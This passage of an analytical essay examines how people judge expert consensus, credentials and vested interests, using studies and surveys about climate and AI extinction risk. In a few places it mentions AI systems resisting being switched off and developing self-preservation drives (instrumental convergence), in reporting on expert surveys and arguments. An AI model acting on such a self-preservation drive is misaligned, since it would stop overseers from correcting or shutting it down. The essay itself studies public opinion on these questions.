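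More fundamentally, these results don't establish the chain. Effects in a chain multiply, so if people passed on a fifth of any change at each step, a shift of 0.47 in perceived consensus would become about 0.09 in belief and 0.02 in support. Those values are close to the figures in the table, but we could also get similar figures if people remembered the number they had just read and otherwise changed very little. Većkalov and colleagues say that their experiment can't test the chain, partly because they didn't measure all of people's beliefs before the message.

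Landrum and Slater object to telling people how many scientists agree. A count leaves out how the scientists came to agree, and makes a conclusion drawn from measurements sound as if it were decided by a vote. The word "consensus" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to a vote, a poll or the state of the published literature. Listeners easily overlook that a count doesn't show whether the scientists reached their views independently.

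### What agreement suggests about the scientists

The gateway model largely leaves out what the listener thinks of the experts. In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) proposed that people who hear about a consensus also use it to judge the scientists. The scientists may agree because they are good at finding the truth, or because they would say the same thing whatever the evidence showed.

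A small calculation using their definitions of skill and bias shows why this matters. Suppose that a fraction *b* of scientists would endorse a claim regardless of the evidence, and that each of the others gets the answer right with probability *s*. The expected share who endorse the claim is then:

if the claim is true: b + (1 − b) × s

if the claim is false: b + (1 − b) × (1 − s)

If nobody is biased and *s* is 0.97, 97% of scientists will endorse a true claim and 3% will endorse a false one. One scientist's endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of about 32, which is very strong evidence. But if 94% are biased and the rest are guessing (*s* = 0.5), 97% will endorse the claim whether it is true or false, and the likelihood ratio is 1. A listener who knows only that 97% agree can't tell these two fields apart.

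Orchinik and colleagues recruited 2,545 Americans who closely matched the national population. First, 837 of them read a paragraph on the history and foundations of climate science, and 861 read one on the institutional checks against bias. The other 847, the control group, read neither. The researchers then asked everyone to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that people are causing climate change. At each level, participants used a 0-to-100 scale to rate their own belief in human-caused climate change, and then the skill and bias of the scientists who accepted it and of those who didn't.

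In the control group, belief rose by 0.24 points for each extra point of agreement, so going from 50% to 99% raised it by about 12 points. For each extra point, the perceived skill of the scientists who agreed rose by 0.15 points and their perceived bias by 0.11. People also rated the dissenters as more skilled and more biased as agreement rose. Skill and bias can rise together because either could explain why a field agrees. The finding on bias is less secure than the one on skill, because in a further sample of 1,446 people from the survey platform Lucid, the level of agreement had little effect on any view of the scientists except the perceived skill of those who agreed.

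Although belief rose with agreement on average, about a quarter of the control group tended to believe less as agreement increased. When agreement rose from 97% to 99%, 54% of participants lowered their belief, perhaps because near-unanimity looks suspicious to many people. But some of these drops are probably noise. At the average rate, two extra points of agreement should raise belief by only half a point, and people who answer on a 100-point scale five times can easily be off by more than that. Also, 42% lowered their belief when agreement rose from 50% to 75%, which is far from unanimous. Noise may not explain all the drops, since participants who lowered their rating of the scientists' skill were more likely to lower their belief as well. Party, education and other demographic details did not predict these drops.

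Orchinik and colleagues also estimated how much of the effect on belief came through participants' views of the scientists. Their estimates were 45% in the control group, 40% in a second sample of 521 people and 9% in the Lucid sample. They suggest that differences between the participant pools may explain the variation. The 9% estimate deserves at least as much weight as the others because it comes from the largest of the three samples and the only one whose analysis they preregistered. Views of the scientists seem to matter, mostly through perceived skill, but the size of their effect is still unclear.

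Orchinik and colleagues assigned the two background paragraphs at random, so these provide better evidence on cause. The one on history raised belief in human-caused climate change by about 2.4 points at any given level of agreement, as much as ten extra points of agreement would. It also raised the perceived skill of the scientists who agreed, and probably lowered that of the dissenters. The paragraph on institutions had a smaller and less certain effect on belief. Neither paragraph noticeably changed perceived bias, though the one on institutions was about the checks meant to prevent it. If AI researchers face similar suspicions, telling the public about peer review and survey methods may do little to remove them. However, all the participants were American, and they compared imagined levels of agreement side by side, which may have made them think harder about the scientists than a single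 real message would.

### Consensus messages about AI

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (*Science Communication*, 2026) applies the gateway model to socially beneficial uses of AI. In two preregistered experiments, consensus messages raised perceived consensus, which was associated with more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope. Through these beliefs and hope, the messages indirectly increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness of it. The indirect effect through beliefs was stronger among people who doubted that scientists can work together effectively, and the effect through hope was stronger among people who thought they can.

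This is some evidence that the model extends to AI. But an indirect effect means only that the message changed the intermediate steps and that these were associated with support, which can occur without a clear rise in overall support. The messages also conveyed good news. A message about catastrophe would have to work through fear and persuade people to accept restrictions on a technology that many of them use.

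Nobody appears to have published a controlled experiment on consensus messages about catastrophic AI risk. The closest is an informal poll in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*. Participants gave their probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, then gave the probability again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their answer, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The argument from expert opinion, which said that experts give a substantial probability to human extinction, "e.g. 5%", did worst of the eleven.

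A commenter on the post suggested a likely reason. Across the poll, the median answer before reading anything was 11% and the mean was 24%, so the experts' 5% gave many participants a reason to lower their estimate. Climate messages have the opposite effect because most people underestimate the consensus, and learning the true figure raises their estimate. But with about 45 people per argument, the ranking could easily be due to chance. Participants rated a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music, the third most compelling of the eleven.

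Other polling suggests that the effect of a 5% figure would depend heavily on who hears it. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,407 American adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. After adjusting the sample to match the population, it estimated a median of 15% and a mean of 26%, but the most common answer was about 1%. Hearing that experts say 5% might therefore worry one large group and reassure another. Many of these opinions are probably not firm. In an earlier Rethink Priorities poll that offered words instead of percentages, an estimated 66% called extinction from AI "not at all likely".

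### The 2023 statement on extinction

Experts can also warn the public without giving a number. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

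Rethink Priorities asked the same 2,407 adults about the sentence within days of its release and estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites two later polls with the same wording, in which 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed. These polls don't show that the signatories persuaded anyone, because they didn't compare people who knew who had signed with people who didn't. The agreement was also fairly shallow, since an estimated 68% of Americans in the Rethink Priorities poll worried at most "only a little bit" about the effects of AI in their daily lives. Under the gateway model, people who accept that a risk is serious should also worry about it, but most of those who agreed seem not to have worried much.

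To find out why people disagreed, the organisation asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans to explain their answers in their own words. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the replies of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and a reply could count under more than one:

- 36% said that other problems mattered more, often climate change;
- 23% said that AI would not cause extinction;
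- 22% said that AI was not a threat yet;
- 9% said that people would keep AI under control, and another 9% pointed to its benefits;
- 5% said that AI was not capable of such harm;
- 3% called the idea science fiction.

Distrust of the signatories was not among the themes. The most common objection was partly a reaction to the wording, since many respondents thought it absurd to put AI beside nuclear war. Some might well still support action on AI. The few who mentioned science fiction came closest to criticising the people behind the warning, whom one respondent accused of watching too many films.

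The signatories' credibility may still have made a difference. The question was about the statement, so people naturally wrote about AI. Rethink Priorities also warns that the reasons people give may be rationalisations, and someone who distrusts technology executives might write that the danger is exaggerated. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports such distrust in a five-country survey, in which 42% of people thought that AI developers don't have the public's interests and safety in mind, against 33% who thought they do.

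### Persuasion by argument

A speaker can also give the reasons for worrying and let the audience judge them. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then spent about 35 minutes asking him questions and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions after that. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares were able to match surveys from before and after the event for 89 of them.

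The mean estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't change their answer, but 29 raised it and six lowered it. The largest change was among the 15 people who had previously heard "a little" about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimate, none lowered it, and the group's mean rose by 12 points. The mean rose by three points among the 32 who had heard "a great deal". None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate and two lowered it, but ten people are too few to support any conclusion about experts.

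An average rise of six points is larger than the 1.3 points that AI Impacts found for its written arguments, but the Harvard audience had listened for an hour. They had also chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group that heard a different talk. The 40 people who answered only the first survey may have included some who left unimpressed. Those who stayed answered straight after the talk, when they may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. Soares also co-wrote the paper. The event doesn't isolate the effect of argument either, because the audience could see that Soares had written a book and that Harvard had invited him, which are both credibility cues. The event does suggest that people who know little about AI risk can change their minds quickly when someone explains it to them, though it doesn't show whether the change lasts.

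The last step of the gateway model is action, but persuading people that a risk is real doesn't necessarily get them to act. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Within the jobs and children themes, messages that described a risk beat those that appealed to a consensus.

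Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result by people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and their lack of personal experience of an AI catastrophe. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for these explanations in the case of AI. Their method also measures only relative preference, so it doesn't show that warnings about extinction fail. One theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had moved people strongly. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message can make a large difference, as happened with mental health. The paper also comes from campaigners who already thought talk of extinction was a poor way to mobilise the public. It is still reasonable to think that a danger to one's own job or child moves people more than a danger to the species, and the ranking held across most demographic groups.

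### Why a spread of probabilities may work differently

The 97% in the statement that 97% of climate scientists agree is the share who gave the same answer to a yes-or-no question. The 10% from the latest AI Impacts survey is a median estimate of a probability. Because both are percentages, a hurried reader could take the second to mean that one researcher in ten is worried. Even a reader who understands it correctly has to decide whether a 10% chance is a lot, which depends on how bad the outcome would be and what it would take to prevent it.

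The spread may also damage the researchers' credibility. In the experiment by Orchinik and colleagues, people thought scientists were less skilled when fewer of them agreed. In the formula above, 50% agreement is the expected result when unbiased scientists are guessing. People who learn that some AI researchers put the risk near zero and others above one half may decide that these researchers can't tell how large the risk is. That would be fairly sensible, because estimates so far apart can't all be close to the truth, but it would be less sensible to infer that the risk is small.

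A wide spread of estimates also lets people choose an expert who agrees with them. Rethink Priorities lists public estimates of about 2% from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, 3% from the philosopher William MacAskill and over 90% from Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author. It advises anyone who reports such figures to show the whole distribution. This is more honest than giving a single number, but it makes picking a favored expert easier.

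A campaigner can present a range of risk estimates as agreement by choosing a threshold and reporting the share of researchers who meet it. In the 2024 survey, 51% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more, which sounds like a divided field. A lower threshold raises the share but weakens the claim. If nearly every researcher agreed only that the risk is above zero, an official would learn almost nothing. The 72% who wanted more safety research may be a more useful figure to quote.

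It is uncertain whether 72% is high enough to persuade people. The longer message that Većkalov and colleagues tested added that 88% of surveyed UN climate panel authors consider climate change a crisis, and it worked no better than the 97% statement alone. One explanation they offer is that 88% leaves too much visible dissent, in which case 72% would probably do worse. The other is that participants had already guessed 84%, so they learned little from the figure. If the second explanation is right, 72% could still persuade people who expect fewer AI researchers to be concerned. Nobody seems to have measured what share the public expects.

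## Credentials and the question of who counts as an expert

The share of AI experts who agree with a claim depends on who counts as an AI expert, and the people who run surveys usually decide this by credentials. A credential is third-party certification that someone is competent in a field, such as a degree, a professorship, a scientific prize or a peer-reviewed paper. Each one certifies competence in a particular field, so before using credentials to judge the claim that AI may cause a catastrophe, a reader has to know which field the claim belongs to.

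### Which field the claim belongs to

No single field covers it. For AI to cause a catastrophe, developers have to build systems capable of doing that much harm. Something then has to direct those systems towards harm, whether a fault in their training or a person who wants to do damage. Finally, the people and institutions that might prevent the catastrophe have to fail. The probability of the whole is

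P(catastrophe) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

where p₁ is the probability that developers build such systems, p₂ the probability that the systems then turn towards harm on that scale, and p₃ the probability that nobody stops them. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

Suppose a machine-learning researcher knows for certain that p₁ is 0.8, but knows only that p₂ and p₃ are each between 0.1 and 0.7. The chance of catastrophe could then be anything from 0.8% to about 39%. The numbers are invented, but they show how someone can know the probability of one step exactly and still not know whether the overall risk is small or large.

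Machine-learning researchers know how training works, what current systems get wrong and which new methods look promising. This knowledge helps with p₁ and part of p₂. It helps less with predicting dates, since their forecasts move by decades when a question is reworded, and very little with predicting how governments would respond to an emergency.

AI safety researchers concentrate on p₂. They know the arguments that a trained system might pursue goals its developers never intended, and they test these arguments on existing systems. But most of the arguments concern far more capable systems, which nobody can study yet. Security specialists know more about deliberate misuse and about how seemingly sound defences fail in practice. Most of their experience is with human attackers, and it is unclear how much would apply to a machine that nobody had told to attack.

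Economists can help answer whether developers would release a system they had doubts about, because they study how firms behave under competition and how quickly they adopt new technology. But their data come mostly from ordinary times and include nothing like a catastrophe on this scale. Historians can describe how governments and companies handled earlier dangerous technologies, including near misses, but they have few cases to work from, and people who disagree about AI also disagree about which cases resemble it.

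Survey respondents still have to combine all this into a probability. Forecasters practise doing this, and good ones avoid common mistakes such as ignoring how often similar events have happened before. But they depend on other people to explain the technology, and there are no earlier cases of human extinction to count.

### Four hard cases

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Hinton and Bengio argue that intelligent machines could endanger human civilisation, while LeCun thinks the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe is effectively zero. The award recognised the same body of work, so it gives no reason to prefer one of them to another. Hinton also has a Nobel Prize, but it was for related work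 and adds little on this question. All three are experts on how neural networks learn.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has no university degree. He has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than twenty years and puts the chance of catastrophe above 90%. AI Impacts would invite him to its survey only if he had published at one of its six venues in the previous year. For its Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* required either two years of professional work on AI risk or three substantive works on the subject, a test Yudkowsky would easily pass. Of the study's 272 experts, 269 met the work requirement and 231 met the publication requirement.

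Neither rule seems right for every purpose. The AI Impacts rule excludes people who have spent their careers on the question and includes people who have hardly thought about it. The Delphi rule selects people who know the arguments, but two years spent on a subject doesn't show that someone judges it well. The Delphi rule also favours people who thought AI risk important enough to work on.

The last case is a superforecaster who studied literature and has never written code. This person has a credential of a sort, because forecasting tournament organisers have scored their predictions and certified them as unusually accurate. It is the only one of the four credentials that concerns estimating probabilities, but tournament questions usually resolve within a few years. This person would not count as an AI expert under any of the rules above.

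Hinton and LeCun have the best credentials on how the technology works, Yudkowsky has long experience with the arguments about its goals, and the forecaster has a record of turning evidence into probabilities. Nobody has a credential for the whole claim about AI catastrophe, so it is probably a mistake to ask which of these people is the real expert. A reader can still use credentials, but only to decide whom to believe about a particular step in the argument.

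### Whether the builder of a technology knows its risks

Journalists often introduce Hinton as a "godfather of AI", which suggests that he must know how dangerous it is. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. X built the technology.
2. People who build a technology understand how it works.
3. People who understand how a technology works can tell what harm it will do.
4. Therefore, X can tell what harm the technology will do.

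The first premise is imprecise. Hinton helped to develop the methods behind modern AI, but large teams of engineers, most of them unknown to the public, built the systems people now use. The second premise holds less well for AI than for bridges. Developers train a neural network rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and they then have to run experiments to find out what it has learned.

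Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. A chemist who invents a painkiller knows how it acts on the body, but has no special knowledge of how companies will market it or how freely doctors will prescribe it, which also affect how many people become addicted. Similarly, being good at building AI doesn't make someone good at predicting what companies, armies and criminals will do with it. Even within computing, expertise can be narrow. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks catastrophe is almost certain, points out that "a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert".

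Defenders of the argument can reply that the chemist will still probably realise that the drug is addictive before most people do. Some dangers come from the technology itself, and the people who build AI may have seen unreleased systems misbehave or safeguards fail. This is a good reply, but it supports only the weaker premise that people who understand a technology can tell which harms it makes *possible*. Builders then deserve a hearing when they say that a system could resist being switched off, but they have much less authority when they say there is a 10% chance that this will end in disaster.

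The argument that those who built the technology can tell what harm it will do also supports opposite conclusions about the risk. LeCun has as good a claim as Hinton to have built it, and he expects no catastrophe. Anyone who quotes one of them because he built it needs another reason to ignore the other.

### How much AI experts know about AI safety

Severin Field, who wrote *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested directly whether expertise in AI brings familiarity with AI safety. He e-mailed about 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at the NeurIPS conference, and got answers from 111. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics. They rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety:

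| Idea | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem: making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight: keeping control of systems as they become more capable than people | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence: the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue subgoals such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal | 21% | 63% |
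| Coherent extrapolated volition: having AI pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 8% | 77% |

The paper's abstract says that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, which overstates their ignorance. Some of that ignorance also reflects how specialised the terms are. Few people outside AI safety have any reason to know coherent extrapolated volition, a concept Yudkowsky introduced. Many respondents didn't know specialised ideas from machine learning either. About 43% had little or no familiarity with empirical risk minimisation, the principle of choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data. Still, more than half of respondents were barely familiar with two of the central ideas in the debate about catastrophe.

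People who knew these ideas tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. This is a weak relationship, accounting for only about 5% of the variation in belief, though the paper's conclusion calls it strong. Among those who knew instrumental convergence, 29% expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest, but the informed group had at most 23 people, so the gap amounts to about three people.

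Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature rather than from disagreeing with it. The relationship could just as easily run the other way, because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about it, while sceptics may see little point in studying ideas such as instrumental convergence. The safety researchers in the sample could account for much of the correlation, since they know the terms and are worried. Most of them came from an AI safety fellowship programme that also funded the survey.

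People can also accept an idea without knowing the term for it. In the survey, 63% of respondents had little or no familiarity with instrumental convergence, but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs. At least some respondents must belong to both groups. The most concerned participants were also slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic could use the same reasoning to claim that worry comes from not knowing how AI works.

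A randomized experiment could help separate these explanations, and the survey included a small one. Each participant read one of four short texts: three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article about AI that did not discuss extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but too little to show that the texts had caused it. Only 87 people got this far in the survey, about 22 per text. They also read for less than five minutes, which is a poor substitute for knowing the literature, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if machine-learning researchers studied AI safety properly.

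### How the choice of experts changes the answer

Academics and safety researchers gave very different answers in that survey. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 3.27 for the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, industry professionals 3.57, and safety researchers 1.57. All the averages for safety researchers are whole sevenths, which suggests that only seven of them answered, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But a panel with equal numbers of academics and safety researchers would have averaged about 2.4, which leans towards disagreeing with the statement, whereas academics alone leaned slightly towards agreeing.

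Surveys of a broad range of AI experts tend to find them more favourable to AI than the public is. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,013 experts living in the United States with 5,410 American adults. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed both groups in the second half of 2024.

| View | AI experts | US adults |
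|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| More worried that regulation will be too weak than too strict | 56% | about 60% |

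The last row shows that people who view AI favourably can still be concerned about its regulation. The two groups were also similarly worried about inaccurate information, with 70% of experts and 66% of the public highly concerned.

Pew found its experts among the authors and presenters at 21 conferences, and counted people who work on the ethics, social effects and business uses of AI as well as its technical side. A different mix of experts would have given different results. Overall, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, including 63% of men but only 36% of women. Men must therefore have made up roughly three-quarters of the sample. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50%. Answers also differed by employer. Six in ten experts at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly,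 compared with 39% at private companies.

Pollsters normally correct for an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to groups with too few respondents. Pew Research Center could do this for the public, whose make-up is known from official statistics, but not for the experts. Its *Q&A* on the survey explains that there is no definitive source on who AI experts are. The expert results therefore describe only the people who replied. Any survey of AI experts has this problem, and a larger sample does not solve it.

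A German study found a similar gap with a much smaller expert sample. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 things AI might do within ten years, from driving cars to destroying humanity. Each person rated a random 15 of them on scales from −100 to +100. Averaged over all the scenarios, experts rated risk at 19 and benefit at 15, while the public rated risk at 35 and benefit at −5. Experts also gave risk less weight relative to benefit. In a statistical model of people's overall judgments, perceived benefit had about three times the influence of perceived risk among experts and about twice among the public.

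The groups were furthest apart on some of the most extreme scenarios. Asked how likely AI is to destroy humanity within ten years, experts averaged −76 and the public −20, on a scale where −100 means that it will not happen. These scores are not probabilities, so an expert who answered close to −100 might still see a chance of a few per cent. About 25 experts rated each scenario, so the expert average for any one scenario is rough.

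It is also doubtful whether all 119 respondents were experts. Brauner and colleagues found them through their own academic contacts, public e-mail addresses and recommendations, and required only basic knowledge of AI and more than a year's experience in the field. When asked to rate their own expertise, fewer than half (57) called themselves experts or recognised authorities, while 51 said they were well informed and 11 claimed basic knowledge.

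In both studies, the people who know more about AI are less afraid of it, but this doesn't show that fear of AI comes from ignorance. The experts in both studies chose to work on AI, and three-quarters of Pew's experts expect to benefit from it personally. Their optimism could reflect what they know, what attracted them to the field, or what they stand to gain. It is consistent with the AI Impacts results, in which many of the optimists also saw a real chance of disaster.

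### How people use credentials

Readers don't always treat a credential as evidence of competence. In the climate experiment that Anderson reports, people were much more likely to call a well-qualified author an expert when he took the position that suited their values. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, call this cultural cognition, a tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit one's values. They offer it to explain why the public persistently disagrees about facts on which scientists largely agree. If each side counts as experts only the scientists whose positions suit its values, both can sincerely believe that the experts agree with them.

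Readers can do this even more easily with AI risk, because they don't have to deny anyone's credentials. Someone who dislikes regulation can cite LeCun, someone who distrusts technology companies can cite Hinton, and both will have cited a Turing Award winner. But opinion about AI may not yet follow the same divisions as opinion about climate change. In the Pew survey, 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans worried more about too little regulation of AI than about too much. While the political camps are that close, people may have less reason to judge AI researchers by which side they seem to be on.

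Sometimes the source of a claim makes almost no difference. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran an experiment with 2,142 Americans. Some participants read that AI could cut energy use in buildings, and others read that AI in every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Each message had two nearly identical versions, one attributing the claims to scientists and the other to a news article. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to +100 (positive).

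The good news raised the rating by 20.4 points when it came from scientists and 20.7 when it came from the news. The bad news lowered it by 28.4 points when it came from scientists and 30.4 when it came from the news. Among the many other questions, on regulation, subsidies and household appliances, the source detectably affected only how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. With so many questions, chance alone would produce about one such result. Brodeur and colleagues cite an earlier study of household heating choices in which the messenger's knowledge and trustworthiness also made no difference.

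This is good evidence that the word "scientist" adds little to a specific and plausible claim about AI and energy, but weaker evidence about credentials in general. The news versions reported scientific findings, so readers may have credited those claims to scientists too. The texts also gave no names, titles or employers. In the German study of trust in a neurologist, by contrast, learning about the man's conduct changed how much readers thought he knew.

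Participants in the energy experiment also did not have to choose between two sources that contradicted each other. A reader who has one clear message and no reason to doubt it can accept it, whoever wrote it. Credentials are more likely to matter when a scientist and a journalist disagree.

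## Perceived interest: who gains from a warning or a denial

Readers who can't choose between two well-qualified experts often ask what each stands to gain. The head of an AI company who warns of catastrophe may be advertising a powerful product, and an investor who dismisses the warning may be protecting an investment. Readers with such suspicions tend to confuse three things. People have an interest in a claim if they gain when others believe it. They are biased by that interest if it changes what they believe or say. They look biased if listeners think it has, rightly or wrongly.

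Interests are often public, but bias is much harder to establish, because a researcher who owns shares in an AI company may judge its systems as severely as anyone else. In the cancer-drug studies that Goldman cites, the conclusions were clearly associated with the sponsor's interest, but the comparison doesn't show which company-sponsored studies were biased. Perceived bias is the easiest to measure, since psychologists can ask people whether they think an expert is biased, but the answers don't establish whether the expert is.

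### How listeners discount an interested speaker

*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes an experiment that Wood had run with Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken. Participants read about a small town whose main company had to change how it disposed of waste. Drastic changes might get the company into financial trouble, while gradual ones might permanently pollute the river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of protecting the river. Some participants learned that he had past ties to industry, and others that he had past ties to environmental groups. His audience was either company workers or a group of environmentalists and people whose businesses depended on tourism.

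The lawyer's past could lead participants to expect a *knowledge bias*, a skewed view of the facts, and his audience could lead them to expect a *reporting bias*, an unwillingness to say what he really thought. When the speech fitted his environmentalist past, participants considered him sincere but biased in how he saw the facts, and he persuaded them less than a lawyer with an industrial past did. He was also less persuasive when the speech fitted what his audience wanted to hear, because participants considered him insincere.

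Wood explains the results with two principles from the psychologist Harold Kelley. Under the discounting principle, listeners who see another likely cause for a statement, such as a salary, are less inclined to think the facts led the speaker to make it. Under the augmentation principle, they are more inclined to think so when they see a reason for the speaker to say the opposite.

Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020), in *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion*, also treat perceived bias as separate from perceived dishonesty. In arguments about AI, people often defend safety researchers by pointing out that they are sincere. That is a good answer to a charge of reporting bias, but a sincere belief in a danger can still be biased if it comes from spending ten years among people who share it.

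Testimony against interest is a statement that goes against the speaker's interests, or that the speaker had a motive not to make. *Being Human. Chapter 8*, a textbook chapter in Rozenberg Quarterly, gives the classic example, a 1966 experiment in which a criminal argued persuasively for stronger law enforcement. Wood lists nine papers, published between 1942 and 1976, in which speakers generally seemed more honest and expert, and were more persuasive, when they said something people didn't expect from their character or situation. But the effect did not always appear. In a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano, a speaker who said what people expected lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as a speaker they knew nothing about.

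Interest also affects how closely people look at the evidence. Gierth and Bromme (2020), in *Beware of vested interests*, showed people in a German-language experiment an invented table of results on whether chocolate milk improves memory. Such tables are easy to misread. If 98 patients recover on drug A and 49 don't, while 63 recover on drug B and 21 don't, most people choose A because 98 is the largest number, although B cured three-quarters of its patients and A only two-thirds. Participants then saw a man on Twitter misinterpret the chocolate-milk table in favor of the drink or against it. They read the table more accurately when he was a lobbyist defending his company's chocolate milk than when the same lobbyist argued against it. Whether he argued for or against the drink made no such difference when he was a university scientist or a spokesman for a public health insurer.

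This suggests that suspicion can make people more careful. Testimony against interest may make them less careful. In Wood's own experiment, students read an interview in which a man argued for or against restricting pornography on campus. They judged him less biased when his position clashed with his known views on free speech, but they also remembered fewer of his arguments than students who knew nothing about those views. Perhaps they took the surprising position as sufficient reason to trust him and stopped reading closely. It is unclear whether his position also persuaded them, because the thesis's results section and discussion contradict each other on this. Neither experiment concerned AI, but readers could also scrutinize an alarming claim from an AI company less closely if they think that only a real danger would make a company say it.

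### How much a motive weakens a statement

The worried expert in the earlier example would warn with probability 0.8 if the risk is high and 0.2 if it is low, so her warning has a likelihood ratio of 4. Suppose there is a 50% chance that she would warn regardless of the risk, perhaps because her funding depends on warning. The probability of a warning becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the risk is high and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is low. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.9/0.6, or 1.5.

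Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance she would stay silent whatever the truth, perhaps because her employer dislikes bad publicity. She then warns with probability 0.4 if the risk is high and 0.1 if it is low. Her warnings are rarer, but each still has a ratio of 4. She stays silent with probability 0.6 if the risk is high and 0.9 if it is low, a ratio of two thirds. The table shows how a reader who starts out 10% confident that the risk is high would update.

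| The expert's possible motive | Ratio of a warning | Reader's confidence after a warning | Ratio of silence | Reader's confidence after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 31% | 0.25 | 2.7% |
| 50% chance of warning regardless | 1.5 | 14% | 0.25 | 2.7% |
| 50% chance of silence regardless | 4 | 31% | 0.67 | 6.9% |

A motive therefore weakens only the statements it favours. If an expert whose funding depends on alarm says that a feared problem has not appeared, her statement is as credible as anyone else's. The motive weakens her warnings equally whether it would lead her to lie (reporting bias) or to convince herself sincerely (knowledge bias).

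The table also shows that a warning against the speaker's own interest provides exactly as much evidence as one from a neutral expert. Kelley's augmentation principle suggests that people give it extra weight. This can be justified if they had suspected the speaker of having a motive to warn and then learn that she had a motive not to. It can also be justified if the threat of a penalty makes the speaker wait for better evidence. For example, an expert who would lose her job by speaking might warn with probability 0.4 if the risk is high but only 0.04 if it is low, a ratio of 10. But if the penalty reduces true and false warnings in equal proportion, the ratio stays at 4.

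In *The Bias-and-Expertise Model*, Young and de-Wit (2025) present a fuller model of this kind for political claims. Some earlier models track a source's reliability, and others track its expertise and honesty, but none includes bias. Young and de-Wit argue that these models therefore get partisans wrong. If a politician has praised several of his party's failed policies, the models treat him as unreliable, ignorant or dishonest, and so predict that he will criticise one that worked, whereas most people would expect him to praise it too. In the new model, listeners judge a source's expertise and the strength and direction of its bias. Young and de-Wit report that the model predicted how participants in two studies revised their beliefs.

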